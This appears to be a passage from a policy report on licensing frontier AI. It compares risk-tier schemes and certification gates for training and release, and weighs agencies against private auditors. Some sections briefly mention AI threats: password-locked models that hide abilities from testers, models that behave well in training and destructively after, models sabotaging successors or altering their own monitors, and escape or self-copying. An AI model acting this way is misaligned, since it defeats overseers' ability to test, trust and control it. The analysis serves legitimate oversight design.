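Once a trigger brings a model under a law, the model's tier determines what its developer has to do. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tiers as categories based on expected harm, with the safeguards for each category fixed in advance. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths. Nobody can calculate expected harm reliably for a frontier model, so designers of tiered schemes sort models by things that are easier to observe, such as training compute, test scores or the ability to work without supervision.

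### The model bill's four levels of concern

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote its scheme as a complete bill in April 2024. Its announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the bill provision by provision in *RTFB*.

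Developers have no duties for systems at the lowest level, which lack capabilities likely to pose major security risks. Until the agency changes the rule, this level covers all systems that used less than 10^24 FLOP in their final training run.

Medium-concern systems have a small chance of acquiring such a capability. The starting rule puts every system of 10^24 FLOP or more here unless it belongs in a higher tier. The developer must register a training plan that states the maximum compute, the system's purpose and the training location, and must then test the system every month. If it scores 80% on any benchmark the bill specifies, the developer must report the result and stop training, because the system now counts as high-concern.

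The 10^24 FLOP threshold was low even in 2024, when Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26. At the prices they used, a training run of that size would cost about $700,000. The threshold would also have put Falcon 180B in the medium tier and Llama 3 8B, a better model trained with less compute, in the low tier. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill, thought the threshold should be higher.

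High-concern systems either have a capability that could pose major security risks or are at or very near the frontier, where nobody fully understands the threats yet. Their developers need up to four permits:

| Permit | What it covers | What officials would score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of chips | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
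| Training | One planned system | The highest intended capabilities and why they are safe, a theory that predicts them, a plan for surprises, a compute budget, safeguards against the model escaping |
| Weights | One set of weights | Knowledge of who the customers are, protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | One final model and a specified set of users | Evidence that the model behaves as intended, plans to trace, monitor and shut it down, control of later changes, possible help with weapons or hacking, ability to copy itself or speed up AI research |

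Officials would also score the applicant's reputation, its plans for insurance and incident reporting, and its record of forecasting capabilities. They could require outside audits or limits on compute. The agency would set the pass mark and would have to update the criteria at least once a year. Mowshowitz worried that a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what score would earn a permit, and that judging reputations would let officials favour insiders. The bill could reduce both problems by making some criteria, such as protection against theft, plain requirements. A later version, the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible AI Act* (2025), bases permits on independent private audits.

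Specialised systems could use a fast track with a form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. This spares many harmless products the standard process, but a system's stated purpose doesn't reliably show what else it can do. Jules Robins, a reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that a program meant only to predict supply and demand might need a broad understanding of the world to do so well.

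Open-weight models fit the permit system badly. The bill requires officials to weigh these models' benefits as well as their risks, and forbids approving or refusing them automatically. But a developer that publishes weights cannot trace, monitor or shut down the copies, and by Mowshowitz's count such a model would completely fail five of the eight deployment criteria. The agency would therefore have to ignore much of its scoring system or refuse almost every high-concern open model.

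The bill does not define its top tier, for extremely high-concern systems. The agency would have 12 months after the law passed to write a definition, and 30 months to set the conditions for deployment. A model could therefore enter the tier up to 18 months before its developer knew those conditions. In setting them, the agency must consider whether the developer has a mathematical proof that the system is aligned (reliably does what people intend), and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to replicate by itself. Mowshowitz thought no such system could currently pass, which would make the tier a ban, and he wanted at least a provisional definition.

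### Gladstone's warning time

The bill corresponds to one part of a broader plan by the company Gladstone AI, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024). Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote that plan, *Defense in Depth*, for review by the US State Department, which did not endorse it. The plan proposes interim safeguards for the first one to three years, then a permanent licensing agency with the same name as the bill's.

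Their thresholds depend on a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. In their example, regulators want at least 18 months' warning before anyone could match GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions. The basic relationship is:

fastest unlicensed cluster = compute needed for the model ÷ warning time

Suppose the model to match is the 200-billion-parameter one from the previous section, which took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Training it in eighteen months (about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds) would take a cluster that sustained 5 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 500 chips performing 10^15 operations a second each. An agency that followed this principle could require a licence for any faster cluster. If an outsider might know a method that needs only half the compute, the limit would fall to 250 chips.

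This is a sensible way to control who can catch up with the frontier because it starts from how long officials need to prepare, but it does not measure how dangerous a model is. An 18-month delay might be far too short for a model that designs viruses but unnecessary for one that writes advertisements.

The plan divides models into tiers, but its lead author, Edouard Harris, later explained that all its numerical thresholds were examples, not recommendations. He quoted Time magazine's description of one example, a Tier 3 threshold just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The agency would set the real thresholds. A reply to Harris in *On the Gladstone Report* argued that readers would treat any published number as a proposal, so authors should choose examples they would adopt.

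### Three properties and a cap

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted to stop companies from building AI that surpasses humanity. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he based his tiers mostly on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks with little supervision, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it handles many kinds of task, including ones its developers did not train it for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts, and a general model has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

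| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm, plus controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
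| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP a second in use | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Countries could lift the RT-4 ban by international agreement. For RT-1 and RT-2, the developer would need approval from the authorities wherever people could use the model, so one chatbot could require dozens of separate decisions.

Aguirre classed GPT-4 as strong only in generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as strong only in intelligence. A narrow program that designed dangerous viruses would probably share AlphaFold's tier, RT-1, and its developer would not have to tell the government before training it. The scheme addresses Aguirre's main concern, losing control of AI that can do almost anything, better than it addresses the misuse of specialised tools.

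### Four classes of assessed risk

Anderljung and colleagues divided models according to the results of a risk assessment. They imagined how a regulator might classify four systems with different knowledge of biology:

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer some school biology questions | Nothing extra under frontier rules |
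| None found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that summarises research but has no new ideas | Keeps the weights from high-risk parties and watches closely, for example for 12 months |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Checks who its customers are, restricts uses and retraining, tests its safeguards |
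| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably control | An assistant that can design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture | Does not deploy the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it |

Even experiments on a model in the highest class might need official approval. The other classes leave more room for judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos like a model in the third class when it released the underlying model to the public only with safeguards. If those safeguards had proved unreliable, the same model would have belonged in the fourth class.

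These classes connect duties to danger more directly than a compute threshold does. They also depend heavily on the assessment, so a developer that missed a dangerous capability would put its model in the wrong class and use the wrong safeguards.

### One model under four schemes

The table shows how differently the schemes treat two versions of the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP model: an ordinary one, roughly as capable as GPT-4, and one that can break into computer networks by itself.

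| Scheme | Ordinary version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| Model bill | Medium concern, with a registered plan and monthly tests, or high concern if it is near the frontier | High concern, so the developer needs permits |
| Gladstone | Probably below the example Tier 3 line, but the agency sets the real one | The same if compute alone decides |
| Aguirre | RT-1, and possibly a safety case before release | RT-2, with registration, a safety case and audits |
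| Anderljung and colleagues | One of the two lower classes | Restricted release, or none if the safeguards fail |

In 2024 this model would have been near the frontier, so the bill would have required permits even for the ordinary version. A similar model trained in late 2026 with old methods might be far behind its rivals and stay in the medium tier. Under Aguirre's proposal, its developer would still have to enter the training run in a government database, because that duty starts at 10^25 FLOP.

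The hacking version is not in RT-3 because it matches experts at one task rather than across a broad range. Aguirre's scheme would still require audits before its release, but the developer could train it without official approval of its security, even though a thief could do great damage with the weights.

### Choosing a tier before anyone knows the capability

The bill handles this problem with a provisional tier based on compute, which later tests can raise. But monthly tests may be too slow. Ten thousand chips of the kind described above would train the example model in about 28 days, so its developer might finish before the first test was due. A rule that required a test after each fixed amount of compute would work better. Companies already save copies of a model partway through training, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers could assess these copies.

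To get a training permit under the bill, applicants must predict what their system will be able to do and explain how they will respond if the prediction is wrong, including whether they will stop training. This gives officials specific predictions to check as training proceeds, although researchers are still bad at forecasting individual abilities.

Aguirre's middle tiers have the same difficulty, because a developer cannot measure autonomy or intelligence in a model it has not trained. His compute limits, however, apply before training. He would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are strong in all three properties, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers could avoid strict liability with an approved safety case, so a company unsure about its model would have a reason to prepare for the higher tier.

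Anderljung and colleagues considered exempting a planned model if regulators expected it to perform worse than a model already known to be safe. The exemptions would grow as regulators learned more, but comparing two models is hard when the newer one uses less compute and better data. For finished models, their uncertain class works as a provisional tier, and a model could move down to the lowest class if no clear evidence of severe risk appears during the monitoring period. Twelve months without signs of severe risk are weak evidence of safety if few people have looked for them, so the regulator should also consider how widely and thoroughly people have tested the model.

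### When a model changes tier

Anderljung and colleagues proposed a short reassessment about every three months, and another before any large update, because users keep finding ways to make a released model more capable. If the risk class changed, the developer would promptly change the safeguards. They also said the developer should be able to withdraw a model quickly, which was one of their reasons for not publishing weights until publication appears safe enough. They advised against uses in which a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous, unless the customer had a reliable fallback.

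The bill would require a developer to get a new permit for a substantial change to the model or its users, or for features the original training permit did not cover. Mowshowitz asked what counts as a feature. A new button that clears the chat history probably doesn't affect safety, while a faster version of the same model might. A regulator could avoid much of this ambiguity by asking whether a change affects the results of the dangerous-capability tests.

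Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous. A chatbot might therefore start in a higher tier before anyone has connected it to other software. This reduces unpleasant surprises later, but the developer has to meet the stricter duties even if nobody ever connects it.

### Staying just below the line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously, but thresholds divide developers sharply. Under the bill's starting rule, a developer has no duties for a model trained with 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but needs a registered plan and monthly tests for one trained with 2% more compute. The step from those requirements to four permits is even larger, so developers have more reason to avoid it.

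The law works if a developer stays in a lower tier by making a less dangerous model, but a developer may be able to change the measurement without changing the danger. The bill counts only the compute in the "final training run", so a developer might try to divide its training into several smaller runs, and the agency would need to define the term carefully. A developer might also train a model to score 79% on a benchmark instead of 80%, though the bill would make it an offence to lower a score deliberately to avoid scrutiny.

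Aguirre's accounting rules make it harder to avoid a compute threshold. They count fine-tuning, and they add the compute of a larger model to the total of any model distilled from it. If the example model had been distilled from one that used 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP, its total would be about 1.01 × 10^27, which exceeds the cap even though neither training run did so alone. The method requires developers to keep detailed records, and a company that secretly trained its model on a competitor's outputs would have a strong incentive to omit that from its records.

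A developer could also publish a model just below a threshold, and another company could download it and train it past the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal rules for open models that used one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold. These rules would start at 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP if the threshold were 10^26, and would cover the example model in either case.

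Tiers can also have financial thresholds. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the higher tiers in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, depend on revenue and on AI spending over a rolling 36 months. Because the spending period is rolling, a company would gain little by delaying one large purchase until the next year.

### Who updates the numbers?

Over time, a fixed compute threshold catches more ordinary models and misses more of the dangerous ones. According to *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed its strictest duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon stop identifying the right ones. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast is that 77 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2026.

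Aguirre cited image recognition research that found the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year, about the same rate McKernon and colleagues gave in their registry design. An international agency could lower his cap to compensate, or raise it if safety improved enough. The adjustment might need to be large, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and a cap of 10^27 would not have affected them.

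Gladstone's method lets officials update its limits by repeating the calculation whenever a better algorithm appears. But the limits could become very strict. At the same 2.5-fold rate, the limit of 500 chips would fall to 80 after two years, and many organisations with no interest in frontier AI would need licences.

The Center for AI Policy's bill gives the agency strong powers to update its rules. The agency must review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and correct any that are inadequate. Mowshowitz noted that it should also have to relax thresholds that are no longer necessary. In urgent cases, a new rule could take effect without the usual delay for congressional review. The agency could even reissue a rule that Congress had rejected, as long as it changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%. For example, if Congress rejected a threshold of 10^24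 FLOP, the agency could reissue the rule with a threshold of 8 × 10^23. Mowshowitz, who generally defended the bill, thought this provision should be removed, and a legislature seems unlikely to agree to it.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a formula could lower the compute threshold automatically as new models did better on standard benchmarks. This would leave less to the agency's discretion and let companies predict the changes, but the formula would need new benchmarks once models approached full marks on the old ones. No formula can update the list of dangerous capabilities, and they feared that regulators would gradually expand it. They suggested that legislators name the factors an agency must consider, such as the likely scale and probability of the harm, as Congress did for the list of dangerous pathogens.

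## What would be reviewed at each stage of training and release?

A licensing law has to specify what evidence a developer must show, when officials will review it, and what happens if it is weak. *Certified Safe* contains the most detailed plan. Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the US Department of Energy and divides a model's life into five phases. The agency must approve a document or an action before the developer can enter each new phase, an arrangement taken mainly from aircraft certification.

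| Point of decision | What the developer shows | What happens if the evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| End of planning | Expected training compute | No pass or fail, but a model above the threshold enters the process |
| Before training | Application for training authorisation | The developer cannot start training |
| During training | Test results from partly trained versions | New predictions, tighter security or a forced pause |
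| End of training | The finished model, the certification basis and a plan for testing each requirement | The formal assessment cannot begin |
| Before release | Test results and arguments for every requirement | More tests, changes to the model or a narrower release |
| After release | Repeated tests, incident reports, access for inspectors | A fine, suspension or loss of the certificate |

Nearly every project above the threshold would have its own board of senior agency officials, inspectors and independent machine learning experts. The board would make most of these decisions, and it would watch a project more closely if the developer was new to the process or the design was unusual.

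### From plan to permission

Suppose a company plans the 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP model from the registry example. Training it would take about 174 days on ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second. Before settling the design, the company talks informally with the agency about which features and abilities it could later show to be safe. It then reports how much compute it expects to use, including fine-tuning. The model exceeds Salvador's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so it has to go through the whole process.

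Officials could also make exceptions to review a slightly smaller model, or one with a novel design or novel expected abilities. This would catch some dangerous models that the threshold misses, but developers would find it harder to predict whether their models would be reviewed. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a critique of the secret American framework of 2026, argues that developers should be able to predict this before a training run ends. Salvador's agency could meet that standard if it had to make these exceptions before training started.

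The application for training authorisation has five parts:

- The model's design, its training data and how the company plans to release it, for example through a website.
- A timetable for training, with the number of operations.
- Predictions of how well the model will do on tests at various checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training. Each prediction comes with a range.
- Safety measures for the training period, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected.
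- Security at every site that holds the model, the code that runs it or the credentials that give staff access to it.

The board would examine the predictions most closely, because they determine how much safety and security it requires. It would probably reject an application if it could not confirm that the reasoning behind them was sound. A developer whose predictions are too high has to pay for protection it does not need, and one whose predictions are too low risks a pause in training. At Heim and Koessler's prices, renting the chips for this model would cost about $600,000 a day, so a month's pause could waste $18 million. This gives developers a good reason to predict honestly, though a company close to overtaking its rivals might still risk a pause.

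Once the board has checked the predictions and confirmed that the protections are in place, the agency issues the authorisation, which fixes the design, the timetable, the total compute and the data centres that the company may use.

### Watching the run and writing the requirements

Because training takes months, Salvador has one team of officials monitor the run while another works with the company on what must be proven about the finished model.

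Suppose the company predicted that the half-trained model would solve 20 to 30% of a set of hacking tasks, but it solves 45%. The company must revise its later predictions and restore the board's confidence, either by making revised predictions that prove correct or by arguing that the new ability is no cause for concern. It doesn't have to explain the surprise, since researchers often can't. If the revised predictions are much higher than the old ones, the data centre needs better security. The board can also stop the run if it would probably have refused permission had it seen the new figures. Salvador's extreme case is a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is likely to improve much further.

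Meanwhile, the agency leads work on the certification basis, and the company leads work on the testing plan. Requirements can be as precise as the American aircraft rule that emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. A comparable rule for AI might set a maximum rate of biased answers on a standard test. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions. If the partly trained AI model proved able to browse the internet by itself, officials might add a special condition that it reliably obey the files in which website owners list pages automated visitors should avoid.

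Salvador wanted requirements to be demonstrable, specific and comprehensive. A requirement is demonstrable if there is a test that safe models reliably pass and unsafe ones reliably fail. Being specific conflicts with being comprehensive, because a list of exact test scores can look thorough while leaving out an important danger. Salvador therefore suggested that early lists of requirements could rely more on broad principles, as Schuett and colleagues recommended.

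Writing the list during training lets officials use what they learn from the run. But the company may have spent most of its budget before it knows exactly what it has to prove. Standard requirements in federal rules would reduce this problem, because only the special conditions would be unknown in advance. The agency could also limit special conditions to model abilities the company failed to predict, which would give the company another reason to predict carefully.

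### The case for release

After training, the company carries out the tests in the plan. Testers must try to draw out the model's worst behaviour using any method that future users would have. For example, if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the testers should fine-tune it too. The agency observes some tests and repeats a sample of them, preferably without telling the company in advance which ones. It has full access to the model, including the weights, and builds a private collection of tests over time.

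Some requirements are too broad for any single test. For these the company writes a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Bengio and colleagues also wanted. Salvador suggests a notation that engineers use for submarines and railways, in which the argument forms a tree. At the top is the main claim, perhaps that releasing the model to the public will not make serious cyberattacks much more likely. Below it are smaller claims that together support the main one, and at the bottom is the evidence:

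| Smaller claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model can break into only poorly protected networks | Tests on realistic networks, with the refusal training removed |
| The safeguards stop most harmful requests | Attacks by outside experts who have weeks to find a way round them |
| The company will notice and block users who get through | Trials in which testers pose as criminals |

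A tree like this helps the board find the weakest part of the argument. Salvador mentions a proposal to give each claim a probability and combine them, but the result depends heavily on how the claims are related. If ten claims must all be true and each has an independent 99% chance, the whole argument has only about a 90% chance of holding. Layers of protection can also look much better than they are. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten would together let through only one in a thousand if they failed independently, but one in ten if the same trick defeated all of them. Nobody has good figures for these chances in frontier AI, so the tree is more useful for organising an argument than for calculating a risk.

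If a requirement remains in doubt, the board can ask for more evidence. If the board decides that the model cannot meet the requirement, the company can change the model, but must then repeat a large sample of the tests. The company can instead narrow the release. A model too good at hacking for the public might be suitable for a small group of security firms. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* similarly proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access to a model first. It would also put a time limit on any decision to block a model and make the decision reversible where possible. Time limits would suit cyber risks because defenders can use the delay to repair the flaws the model finds.

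A company that gains approval receives a deployment card, which lists the conditions of release and makes every other kind of release illegal. The card can also require outside monitoring or a way to shut the model down in an emergency. A second document sets out the company's duties after release.

### A slower route to the same gates

Salvador thought a government might first require approval before release, and add approval before training later, when models became more attractive to thieves. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes a more gradual path. At first, a company would only have to tell the government about a planned frontier training run. As models became more capable, it would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, and independent assessors would comment on it. Eventually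 the run might need official approval in advance, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do. The run would not go ahead unless the regulator was convinced that the risks were low enough.

Other duties would become stricter in the same way. Companies would first describe their security, and later have to meet binding standards. Belfield refers to RAND's five increasingly strict levels of security. In 2024 no company met the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies would also share the results of their own safety tests, then let government institutes and other outsiders test their models. Finally, the regulator would decide whether a model could be released. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, more safeguards or further training.

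Belfield's gradual path would let officials practise by comparing several years of risk assessments with the finished models before any assessment decided whether a company could train. Salvador's agency would have to make binding judgements about predictions from the start. But Belfield's steps depend on governments responding as the risks rise, and a government could easily stop after requiring notice. A law could reduce that danger by setting dates or events that trigger each step, provided the tests were ready by then.

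Belfield expected little extra burden, because companies already assess risks when they plan a large training run. This argument is convincing for a duty to share the assessment but less so for pre-approval, because the company would have to keep its staff and chips ready while it waited for an answer. Belfield also assumed that only five to ten companies would matter and that each would train a frontier model once or twice a year.

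In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue from an international relations perspective that it is possible to constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that companies can report, outsiders can verify and independent auditors can check. The companion article, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and China. Each country would then need some confidence in reviews done in the other. Foreign auditors could confirm a compute total or a security measure more easily than an official's opinion of a safety case. Salvador's compute report and security checks would therefore suit a US-China agreement better than the final decision on release would.

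### Judging a model that does not exist yet

Both Salvador and Belfield ask officials to approve a training run before anyone can test the resulting model. Forecasts based on compute and data can estimate scores on familiar tests, but they may miss the unexpected abilities that officials most need to know about.

A board therefore cannot honestly certify before training that the finished model will be safe. In Belfield's version of the safety case, the company argues only that the *training run* is acceptably safe. It can do this without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do, by showing that thieves are unlikely to copy the weights, that staff will test often enough to notice a dangerous ability, and that someone has the authority to stop the run. The argument should hold even if the company's predictions about the model are badly wrong. Approval before training would then depend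 mostly on the company's precautions, much like the registration of a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens.

Checkpoint tests gradually replace the predictions with results. They can justify stopping a run, because a model that has broken into a test network has that ability. They are weaker grounds for continuing it, since a model that fails today may succeed after more training. A partly trained model may also fail a test because it has not yet learned to follow instructions, even if it has the ability being tested, so Salvador wanted testers to fine-tune each checkpoint briefly before measuring it.

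If the company tests the example model after every tenth of the training run, a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for 17 days. Salvador suggests running quick, cheap tests very often and the full set less often. Reinforcement learning needs its own checkpoints because it can add a lot of ability late in training, as it did for OpenAI's o3.

Salvador also mentions that a model might behave well during training and destructively afterwards. No testing schedule fully solves this problem, so if the board takes it seriously, it cannot rely only on the model's good behaviour. The safety case would have to show that security, monitoring and limits on the model's access would contain the damage even if the model's behaviour in testing had been misleading.

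### How serious are the challenges now?

Salvador graded twelve possible problems and called five of them "deep", meaning that approval regulation could not succeed without significant further work on them. One is the compute threshold. Salvador worried that better algorithms would let many companies build models that passed the filter, flooding the agency with applications. By 2026 the larger problem was that most of that year's Claude models did not reach the threshold, so the agency would have had to use its exceptions to review them. The problem is now serious, but a legislature could at least partly address it by choosing a lower threshold or a different trigger.

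A lower threshold would also increase the burden on American companies and the risk that they lose their lead. In Kumar and Manning's middle forecast, 17 new models cross 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and 32 cross 10^25, so the agency might need almost twice as many boards at the lower threshold. Salvador also designed the process for companies that release a new generation every one or two years. Companies now release important models much more often, and a long review could take up most of a model's useful life. Salvador would let small changes to existing models go ahead without a board. The agency could extend this exemption to new models that closely resemble approved ones, but it would first need to test them to confirm the resemblance.

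Writing a complete list of requirements is still difficult. The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* argues that the analytical foundations for AI governance do not yet exist and that people working on it lack even a shared vocabulary. Salvador warned that regulators tend to assume future harms will resemble past ones. Salvador's list covers bias and misinformation as well as catastrophes. A list limited to a few severe dangers would be easier to write but could still miss one that nobody had thought of.

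Officials also need experiments that reliably show whether a model meets each requirement. Government testers have more practice than they did in 2024 and can now measure some abilities, such as hacking, quite directly. Showing that a model lacks an ability is still much harder, which is a serious problem for any requirement that a model be unable to do something.

Companies might also cheat. Volkswagen installed software in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An AI company could similarly submit a "password-locked" model, which imitates a weaker model unless the user enters a password. It could also get one model approved and release another. Salvador's agency has some protection against such cheating that a regulator who first sees the model just before release would lack. Because the agency monitors training, it can compare the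 model it tests with the checkpoints it has already seen.

Companies have a reason to cooperate, because they will soon need approval for their next model. Salvador thought only extraordinary circumstances would tempt them to break the rules. The main example, which is the last of the five challenges, was a company secretly using an unapproved model because it believed it was close to immensely valuable AI.

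### Use inside the company

Salvador treats use by a company's own staff as a form of deployment. The company would need a card for it, but might face fewer requirements on bias than for a public release. The agency would at least know that the model existed, because it had authorised and monitored the training. An agency whose registry applies only at public release might not know about a model used only internally.

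The risk has grown since 2024. According to *Radical Optionality*, engineers at some frontier companies report that current AI systems write a significant majority of the code used to create the next ones. OpenAI wrote in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework that it saw early signs of AI accelerating AI development. A model can therefore influence its successors, and perhaps introduce mistakes or sabotage into them, months before the public can use it, so a review just before public release comes too late to prevent this.

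A rule requiring approval before internal use is difficult to enforce because staff have to use a model to test it. An engineer who asks it to write part of a training program might be testing its programming skill or might just want the program. The training authorisation could base the limit on how staff use the model's output. They could test the model and use it for safety research from the start, but would need approval before putting its code into the company's training systems or letting the model work there unsupervised. Officials could check this from the company's records of code changes, which is easier than guessing an engineer's intentions.

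Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed regular disclosure instead in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Large developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research and how well people were overseeing it, and would report any material change within four business days. The reports would cover gradual changes that never trigger a review, and companies would not have to wait for permission. But four business days could be a long time if a model was already changing the systems that monitor it, and a report alone would not stop the work.

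*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, modeled on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. Within six months, government agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level, and the examiners would check that companies used those safeguards. Examiners present every day could notice if staff started relying on an unapproved model. They would be a useful addition to Salvador's gates, because the board sees mainly what the company submits and what occasional inspections find. They would still need the power to stop the work, or at least quick access to an official who had it.

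### Models that keep changing

In Salvador's scheme, the company and the agency repeat the tests from time to time, using the newest techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities, but the certificate does not need regular renewal. The company must also report harmful incidents and near misses. If it wants to fine-tune the model to fix a safety problem, it notifies the agency, and the model normally stays available while testers repeat some of the evaluations.

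Requiring only a notice makes sense for repairs, since a slow approval process would leave users with the faulty version for longer. It would be a poor rule for upgrades, because a company could get a modest model approved and add the controversial abilities later. This would avoid the testing required before release, when any fine-tuning means repeating a large sample of the tests.

The deployment card could prevent this by setting a maximum score for the model on each test for a dangerous capability. Suppose the board approved the example model when it solved 45% of the hacking tasks and set a limit of 50%. The company could release an update that scored 47% after notifying the agency, but one that scored 60% would need a new decision. The company would have to run the hacking tests before every significant update, even one meant only to improve the model's writing, because training for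 one purpose can change other abilities. It would have to compare each score with the fixed limit, not with the previous version's score.

Models that learn continuously while people use them are even harder to review. Salvador cites research on such methods as one reason new behaviour can appear after release. The weights might change between the test and the board's decision, in which case approval would apply to a version that no longer existed. A company could instead save a copy every few weeks, test it, and let customers use only the latest copy that had passed. This would delay improvements and prevent the model from learning immediately from each conversation, but the board would know which version it had approved.

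## Who could carry out the reviews, and could they stay independent?

Salvador's scheme would need a board for nearly every model above the threshold, staffed by people who can tell a sound safety case from a weak one. A government could hire these people into a new agency, base permits on the findings of private auditors, or license private regulators that compete for AI companies' business. An agency may struggle to recruit experts, and private reviewers may be reluctant to upset the companies that pay them.

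### An agency with its own experts

An agency has no clients, so a company that dislikes its findings cannot take its business elsewhere. Its main difficulty is hiring. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to private companies, and most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the labs that build them. Guha and colleagues say that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. An agency could offer higher salaries, but many of its best recruits would come from the companies it regulates and might hope to return to them.

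Guha and colleagues also opposed a single "superregulator" for AI. At least eight American agencies already have some authority over AI, and some have long experience with it. The FDA approved its first medical device with AI in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. A new agency would have to divide responsibilities with them all and might take their best technical staff. This argument is much weaker against an agency limited to severe dangers from frontier models, because a regulator of medical devices or banks has little reason to ask whether a chatbot can help make a pathogen.

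### From agency scores to private audits

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill relied on agency officials to score each applicant's evidence. Under the bill it published the following April, independent auditors must first confirm that a developer has adequate safeguards against catastrophe (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A new Frontier AI Administration then reviews the audit and can demand more safeguards before it issues a deployment permit.

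The government therefore keeps the final decision but leaves much of the investigation to others. It would need fewer testers, though it would still need people who could recognise a superficial audit.

The new bill would also cover far fewer companies, because it exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. The 2024 bill set the threshold for monthly tests at a training run costing about $700,000.

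Audits in other fields show that results depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. Guha and colleagues cite randomised trials in which environmental auditors reported more truthfully when the company they inspected did not pay them. Other research found that audits are less accurate when the auditor hopes to sell the company other services or has worked with it for a long time. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. It appears to have tightly limited what the auditors examined, and it let outsiders read the report only after they signed a confidentiality agreement.

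Government oversight can improve auditors' work, but it doesn't eliminate deficiencies. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for financial auditors and inspect their work. Researchers have found that its inspections improved audits, but the board still expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022. Financial auditing also has far more settled methods than AI testing.

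### What auditors would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the auditor's job. Its authors include Anderljung and Bengio, who have supported licensing under some conditions, and Dean Ball, who prefers private certification. Not all of them endorsed every claim.

The paper calls for auditors to have deep access to a company's confidential information. They might need to interview staff and examine the inside of a model, the training process, how the company allocates computing power and the records of safety decisions. To protect the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because a test of one public model can miss weak security or a badly run safety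 team.

An audit team needs to understand model testing, safety research, computer security and corporate governance. Few organisations have all these skills, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that several specialist groups could work together. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the strongest independent testing now comes from small organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. These testers have reason to worry that they will lose access to the next model if they write a harsh report. A law that guaranteed access would remove this worry, with or without licensing.

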